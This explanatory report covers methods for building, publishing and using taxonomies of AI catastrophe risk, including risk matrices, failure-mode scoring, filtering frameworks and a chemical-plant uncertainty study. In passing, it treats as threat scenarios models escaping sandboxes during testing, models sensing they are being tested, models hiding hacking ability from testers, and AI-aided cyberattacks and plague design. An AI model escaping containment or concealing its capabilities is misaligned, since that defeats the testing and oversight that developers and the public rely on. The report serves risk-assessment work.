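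Past disasters in other fields can supply test scenarios that are real and include the final harm. The analyst removes the names and the technology from a disaster, then checks whether the taxonomy has a category for an AI version. Reduced in this way, Buncefield is a case in which an instrument gives a falsely reassuring reading, a safeguard does not work because people misunderstood how to set it up, and a dangerous process continues. The guideword taxonomy has a category for the bad reading but none for the badly installed safeguard. That gap is realistic, since all four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment happened because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet during tests that were supposed to run without it.

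That analogy works well partly because it was chosen after the AI incidents had happened. For a fair test, researchers would choose disasters by a rule, such as every accident that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated in a given year, and rewrite them before anyone looked at the taxonomy. The rewriting also needs limits, because a vague enough version of any disaster will fit any taxonomy. History also has few useful parallels for a machine that can detect that people are testing it. Analogies can therefore help researchers find missing pathways through organisations and equipment, but they are much less useful for finding pathways peculiar to AI.

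### What to publish with a taxonomy

Outsiders can run these tests only if they know what the taxonomy was supposed to cover and how its makers built it. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a *risk register*, the record of the risks an organisation has identified, should state the scope and assumptions behind the search, the methods used, and the changes from one version to the next. The same list would suit a published taxonomy. For the release example, the record might look like this:

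| Item | What to record | What it lets others check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pathways from one company's release decisions to mass death; theft of the model excluded | Whether a missing pathway is an oversight or a deliberate exclusion |
| Method | Guidewords on five nodes; six people for 30 hours; the papers they had read and the AI models they had used | Whether a second team's search was independent |
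| Assumptions | Testers can measure hacking ability; the model does not hide it | Which pathways to reconsider if an assumption fails |
| Versions | The date, each change and the reason for it | Whether an incident came before or after the category that fits it |

The date matters because, if a taxonomy gained a category for sandbox escapes in September 2026, its makers can't count the escape at OpenAI in August as a success. Comparisons also go out of date. The AI Risk Repository has grown by more than three-quarters since Rao's group used it, so the shares in their comparison may no longer hold.

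Each time a taxonomy is revised, counts from before and after the change are no longer comparable. If version 2 divides "malicious use" into cyberattacks and biological weapons, someone has to sort the old cases again or keep a table that links the old categories to the new ones. Golpayegani and colleagues maintained their vocabulary of AI risks through seven versions of the EU's AI Act between 2021 and 2024, so keeping up with frequent changes is possible. They also published it in a machine-readable format, which makes it easier for others to compare versions automatically.

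Publishing two more items would help and take little work. The makers could publish the coding rules and both coders' labels from before they discussed their differences, so that others can recalculate kappa and see which categories people confuse. They could also publish a list of the pathways and incidents that did not fit anywhere, which the next team would want to read first.

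## Using a taxonomy to set priorities

The usual way to decide which pathways to work on first is to score each category for how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, then combine the scores. How well this works depends on how finely a company has divided its categories and how much anyone knows about the likelihoods.

### Matrices and priority numbers

A severity scale puts harms in order, for example from a few injuries to millions of deaths. A likelihood scale does the same for chances, either in words such as "seldom" or in percentages. A *risk matrix* crosses the two scales and gives each combination a rating, which analysts choose before they place any risks in it. Britain's National Risk Register, as Touzet and colleagues note, uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Here is an invented one for an AI company looking ten years ahead:

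| | Under 1% | 1–2% | 2–10% | Over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of deaths | Moderate | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Thousands of deaths | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme |
| Dozens of deaths | Low | Low | Moderate | High |

In FMEA, the *risk priority number* is the product of a failure's scores out of 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Suppose a company gives scores of 4, 6 and 5 to a program that leaves crashed tasks out of a test result, and 10, 1 and 8 to the theft of a model for use in a mass attack. The priority numbers are 120 and 80, so the company would fix the program first. Multiplying the scores treats mass death as two and a half times as bad as a misleading test result, but the severity scores were only meant to show which is worse.

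Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails because of faults in its design, so it has no comparable failure rate to score.

### Filtering hundreds of scenarios

A thorough search can produce hundreds of scenarios, too many to analyse closely. Haimes, Kaplan and Lambert (2002), in *Risk Filtering, Ranking, and Management Framework Using Hierarchical Holographic Modeling*, recommend screening them with verbal ratings first and saving numerical estimates for those that remain. A report for Virginia's transport department, *A Risk Assessment Methodology for Critical Transportation Infrastructure* (Haimes, Lambert and colleagues, 2002), explains the eight phases:

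1. Analysts describe the system from several perspectives and list what could go wrong.
2. They drop scenarios that fall outside the decision-maker's responsibilities or time frame.
3. They rate the rest in a matrix, with likelihoods from "unlikely" to "frequent", and usually set aside the low and moderate risks.
4. They check the system's defences against each remaining scenario using 11 criteria, such as whether anyone would detect the problem in time and whether the harm is reversible.
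5. They replace the verbal likelihoods with probabilities, based on data or expert judgement, and rank the scenarios again.
6. They compare ways to reduce the top risks, including the costs.
7. They check those plans against the scenarios they filtered out earlier.
8. They revise the analysis as they gain experience.

Phases 2 and 3 could both remove an AI catastrophe pathway from the analysis. No one at any single company is responsible for a race among all of them, so every company might drop that pathway in phase 2. In phase 3, the Virginia report's definitions give a scenario with high consequences and low likelihood only a moderate rating, so it is usually set aside. Phase 7 reconsiders the scenarios that were removed, but exempting the worst severity category from the phase 3 filter would be safer.

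### How splitting a category can hide a risk

Suppose the company with the matrix above expects that either an AI-enabled cyberattack or an engineered disease would kill thousands of people. It gives the cyberattack a 3% chance over ten years and the disease a 2.5% chance. An analyst then replaces "cyberattack" with two categories that don't overlap, each with a 1.5% chance.

| Before the split | After the split |
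|---|---|
| Cyberattack: 3%, high | Attack on a power grid: 1.5%, moderate |
| | Attack on a water supply: 1.5%, moderate |
| Engineered disease: 2.5%, high | Engineered disease: 2.5%, high |

The chance of a cyberattack is still 3%, but cyberattacks have fallen from the company's top priority to joint last. If the company sets moderate risks aside, it will do nothing about cyberattacks. An analyst who wanted the company to ignore a danger could split it this way on purpose.

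The company can prevent this by setting the level of detail before rating anything. For example, it might rate one category for each means of attack and list the possible targets underneath without rating them. If someone later splits a category, the company adds the parts together before ranking, counting any overlap only once. It could instead rate everything at the finer level, which would also keep cyberattacks ahead, but then it would have to split diseases too, perhaps into viruses and bacteria at 1.25% each, and lower the cut-offs for each rating.

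The company should record percentages as well as ratings, because it needs percentages to add the parts back together. According to the international standard on risk assessment, quoted in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015), nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one.

### Cox's criticism and the replies

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that a risk matrix can be worse than useless. His example, which Vatanpour and colleagues explain, is a matrix with two levels of frequency and two of severity. A risk gets a high rating if both are high, a low rating if both are low, and a medium rating otherwise.

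Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, anything under 0.5 counts as low, and frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, so worse harms are rarer. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 gets a medium rating, and the product of the two is 0.065. A risk with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 gets a low rating, but its product is 0.14, more than twice as large. In this example, every low-rated risk is larger than every medium-rated one. A company that used the ratings to choose between a medium risk and a low one would always deal with the smaller risk first, while choosing at random would be right half the time.

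The example is artificial, but severe harms are often rarer than mild ones, partly because people work hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition for Cox's problem, but the matrix still ranked the real infections reasonably. The researchers found a reversal only after they added made-up data points that followed the same trend. They did confirm another of Cox's complaints, because the largest risk rated low was about 1,000 times the smallest risk with that rating. They advise people to keep using matrices, but not to base decisions on the matrix alone.

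That is a reasonable conclusion from a small test. The severity figures were rough judgements in powers of ten, and both scales of the matrix were logarithmic, which makes reversals less likely than in Cox's example.

The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the University of Cambridge, describes a redesigned matrix whose cells get bigger as the risk increases. Britain used this design in its 2020 risk register. People who used it to compare risks still got 7 of 18 questions wrong. A new layout also can't correct the scores people enter. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, examines 30 papers that use matrices and discusses *centering bias*, the tendency to avoid both ends of a scale.

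For a taxonomy of AI catastrophes, the coarse ratings are probably a bigger problem than the reversals. Nearly every category would go in the top row of the company's matrix, where a disaster that killed two million people would get the same rating as human extinction if the two were equally likely.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Matrices simplify estimates that may already be poor. In the ASSURANCE project, which the European Union funded from 1998 to 2001, seven teams from research institutes, consultancies, a university and a regulator analysed the same plant to test how poor such estimates can be. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

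The plant stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. It had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a truck station. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and could ask the staff questions.

Some teams looked for hazards by working down from a major accident to its causes. Others used bottom-up methods such as HAZOP, or divided the plant into areas and went through checklists. The scenarios they selected differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important events. Teams used terms such as "likely event" and "catastrophic event" to mean different things. Similarly, the two British defence contractors rated the severity of some shared hazards very differently.

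The teams then analysed a common set of 11 events. Six teams estimated how often each event would happen. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for five of the events, before and after the teams agreed on some basic assumptions.

| Event | At first | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
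| A 4-inch pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

At first, one team expected the truck arm to fail about once in 270 years, while another expected about once in 6.7 million years. Some of the differences between teams had simple explanations. For example, one team analysed 10 metres of a pipeline and another analysed 1,000. The teams also used different handbooks of failure rates, or took different numbers from the same handbook.

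Shared assumptions brought most of the pipe estimates much closer together. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as about one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck arm. This slightly understates the spread, because estimates for the ship arm still differed by a factor of more than 600, and the spread for the truck's tank grew after one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

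Extra detail can also raise an estimate, as happened with the truck arm. One team divided the event into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck moving by accident, a defective flange (the rim that joins two pipes) and a faulty connection. General failure data existed only for the break. The team had to guess figures for the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total.

The six teams largely agreed on which events were most and least likely, even though their frequency estimates differed hugely. All six ranked the bursting of a truck's tank as least likely, and four ranked the ship arm as most likely. In the recalculated figures, the ship arm was most likely for all six teams, but the truck's tank was least likely for only four.

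The order may have held up better than the numbers partly because a cautious team tends to be cautious about everything. The same team gave the highest first estimate for nine of the 11 events, and multiplying all of a team's estimates by ten doesn't change their order. Some teams had also used the same handbooks, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence that the order was right.

The seventh team used a deterministic approach, counting how many independent failures an accident would need instead of estimating frequencies. By this measure, a truck's tank bursting was among the most likely events and the ship arm failing was among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how strong they are. If four barriers each fail one time in five, all four will fail together once in 625 times, whereas a single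 strong barrier might fail once in 10,000.

The teams also disagreed about how far the harm would reach. Their estimates of the distance at which gas from a pressurised tank bursting in calm weather would kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. They also interpreted a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some imagined all the ammonia escaping at once, others the inner tank failing while the concrete wall around it held, and one a break in 40% of the roof. The coordinators judged that how a team defined the scenario added more uncertainty to the final risk than any other factor. An AI company should therefore write out each pathway in full before anyone scores it.

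The project had invented a dense population around the plant. Despite the disagreement, every team that calculated the risk to that population found it too high by the Dutch standard. For accidents with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 people affected, and the standard allowed 10.

### Estimates for AI pathways

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes one of several proposed ways to score AI risks. It starts from the PRA for AI hazard taxonomy. The assessor takes one aspect of the system at a time, such as its knowledge of biology, and asks what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. The assessor then rates the severity and likelihood of each pathway to harm, using standard tables with concrete reference points. The results are risk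 levels, not exact probabilities, and the assessor records the uncertainty at each step.

The framework is designed for breadth over precision, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" can be more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This suits a field where overlooking a pathway may be worse than misjudging one. The reference points should help assessors score more consistently, but nobody can check whether the likelihood levels are right without a record of AI catastrophes.

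Khlaaf adapts a *hazard risk index* from American military practice. The analyst gives each hazard a number from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a letter from A (frequent) to E (improbable). For example, a skin cancer detector trained on too few images of darker skin gets 2B (critical and probable). The analyst then proposes safeguards and rates the hazard again as if they were in place. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a general model, because the model's risk across all possible uses is too broad to assess.

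The index would do little to rank catastrophes, because its top severity level already includes a single death. Ranking them would have to rely on the likelihood letters, and Khlaaf says that how to determine a hazard's likelihood is beyond the paper's scope.

More recent work attaches estimates to each step of a pathway. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which Murray and colleagues published in 2025 and others have applied to cyberattacks. The analyst estimates how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage they do. To make these estimates, the analyst starts with figures from past attacks, then asks experts how much a model with a given test score would change those figures.

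Suppose 20 groups each make two attempts a year to shut down a power grid. Each attempt has a 50% chance of getting past the first defence, a 20% chance of reaching the control system from there, and a 10% chance of then causing a blackout. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%, so the groups cause 0.4 blackouts a year on average. If an AI model raises the chance at the last step to 40%, the average becomes 1.6. The ability to cause a blackout from the control system is the one to watch most closely, because a perfect model could multiply the chance of success at that step by ten but could only double it at the first step.

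Estimates like these can be badly wrong if the steps are related. Suppose half the attackers have an AI model that gives them a 90% chance of success at each of three steps, and the other half have a 10% chance at each. Multiplying the average chance at each step, 50%, gives an overall success rate of 12.5%, but the true rate is 36.5% because attackers who are good at one step are good at all of them. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. Checking every pair of parameters for a relationship quickly becomes a lot of work, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

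### Why likelihoods are weaker for AI

The ASSURANCE teams had handbooks of failure rates for pipes and tanks, but their estimates still differed by factors of thousands. They differed most on the truck arm, where one team had to guess how often three of the four causes occur. Most steps in an AI catastrophe are more like those three causes, because there is little failure data for them.

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found problems with every source of data. Benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) can show that a model has an ability, but not how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. Incident reports rarely show how much the AI contributed. Expert judgement can't fully make up for missing data, because experts need data to base their judgements on.

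To work out how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks, analysts also need to know how many attacks would succeed without it. This baseline will become harder to observe as more attackers use AI, so researchers may have to recruit people and compare how well they do with and without a model.

Past data are also useful only if the system stays much the same, as the National Academies point out in their report on nuclear risks. Attackers change their methods when a defence works, and AI models keep changing too. The National Academies still consider near misses and data from similar systems useful, provided analysts check whether this evidence applies to present conditions.

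Likelihoods are still useful. ASSURANCE suggests that people can agree on the extremes of a ranking while disagreeing greatly about the numbers. A company could ask its experts to rank the pathways independently and act first on those that nearly everyone puts near the top. It should put less trust in the order of the pathways in the middle.

### Rankings that need less

If the estimates are good, few alternatives are better than ranking by expected harm. It accounts for both likelihood and severity, and a company can use it to compare what different safeguards achieve for their cost. When the likelihoods are mostly guesses, it may be better to rank by something easier to judge.

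**Shared steps.** A company can rank safeguards by how many pathways each could block. This invented table has four possible safeguards:

| Pathway | Better tests | Secure storage | Secure storage and sandbox | Stronger grid defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases a model after a bad test, and criminals cause a blackout | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A thief copies the model and causes a blackout | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
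| A thief copies the model and designs a plague | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model escapes during a test and causes a blackout | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| People come to depend on AI too much to switch it off | No | No | No | No |

Securing both the storage and the sandbox blocks everything that securing the storage alone blocks, as well as the escape. If the two options cost the same and work equally well, securing both is better whatever the likelihoods are. It may also stop thefts and escapes that lead to harms nobody has listed. Analysts miss this benefit when they calculate expected harm only from listed pathways.

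But securing both and strengthening the grid each block three pathways, so choosing between them requires more than a count. Securing both blocks a plague, while strengthening the grid blocks a blackout after a bad test, and the company would have to estimate the likelihood and severity of each to know which safeguard matters more. The count also depends on how finely the company divides its pathways, so it needs to fix a level of detail too. None of these safeguards addresses growing dependence on AI, which a company could easily neglect if it ranked only by shared steps.

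Priorities should depend partly on how much time is left to act, because some safeguards take years to build. Suppose operators need four years to strengthen a power grid and expect that models will be able to attack it five years from now. Setting up screening for synthetic DNA orders takes one year, and the models that would make it necessary are six years away. That leaves one year to spare for the grid and five for the screening. A government department in charge of both should start with the grid, even if a plague would do more expected harm, because it can still finish the screening in time.

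This ranking requires a forecast of when a danger will arrive, which may be as uncertain as its likelihood. It can also lead people to spend all their time on urgent but minor problems. Ranking by expected harm is better when there is enough money and staff to work on everything at once, or when a delay would make little difference.

**Reversibility.** People can rebuild after a long blackout and learn from it, but not after extinction. Haimes and colleagues include irreversibility among their 11 criteria, along with how long the effects last and whether they spread to other systems. Analysts can often judge these more confidently than likelihood. Still, a ranking by reversibility alone would put an almost impossible extinction above a likely war that killed millions. Reversibility works better for choosing between pathways with similar expected harm, or for keeping a rare catastrophe on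 the list when a matrix would filter it out.

Some pathways become irreversible gradually. A country that depends on AI to run its power grid can still retrain engineers to run it by hand this year, but perhaps not in 20 years, after the last people who did so have retired. For such pathways, the time left to act ends when the change becomes irreversible, which may be long before anyone is harmed.

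Sometimes the best next step is to study a hazard further before deciding whether to buy a safeguard. Suppose a company can spend 10 units on a safeguard that would fully prevent a harm of 100 units. It thinks the chance of the harm is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. The average is 16%, so the expected harm is 16 units and the company should buy the safeguard. If a study could first reveal the true chance, the company would skip the safeguard at 2%, for an expected loss of 2 units, and buy it at 30%, for a cost of 10. The average would be 6 units instead of 10, so the study is worth up to 4 units.

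Now suppose the chance is either 30% or 90%. The expected harm is much larger, at 60, and the uncertainty is wider. But the company should buy the safeguard either way, so the study is worth nothing. A ranking by expected harm would put this pathway first, which is right for spending on safeguards but wrong for spending on research.

This ranking still needs rough probabilities, and it assumes that the study will find the right answer. A company could also use the ranking as an excuse to keep studying a danger instead of dealing with it. Before paying for a study, the company should write down which results would change its decision and when it has to decide, because a three-year study can't inform a decision due next year.
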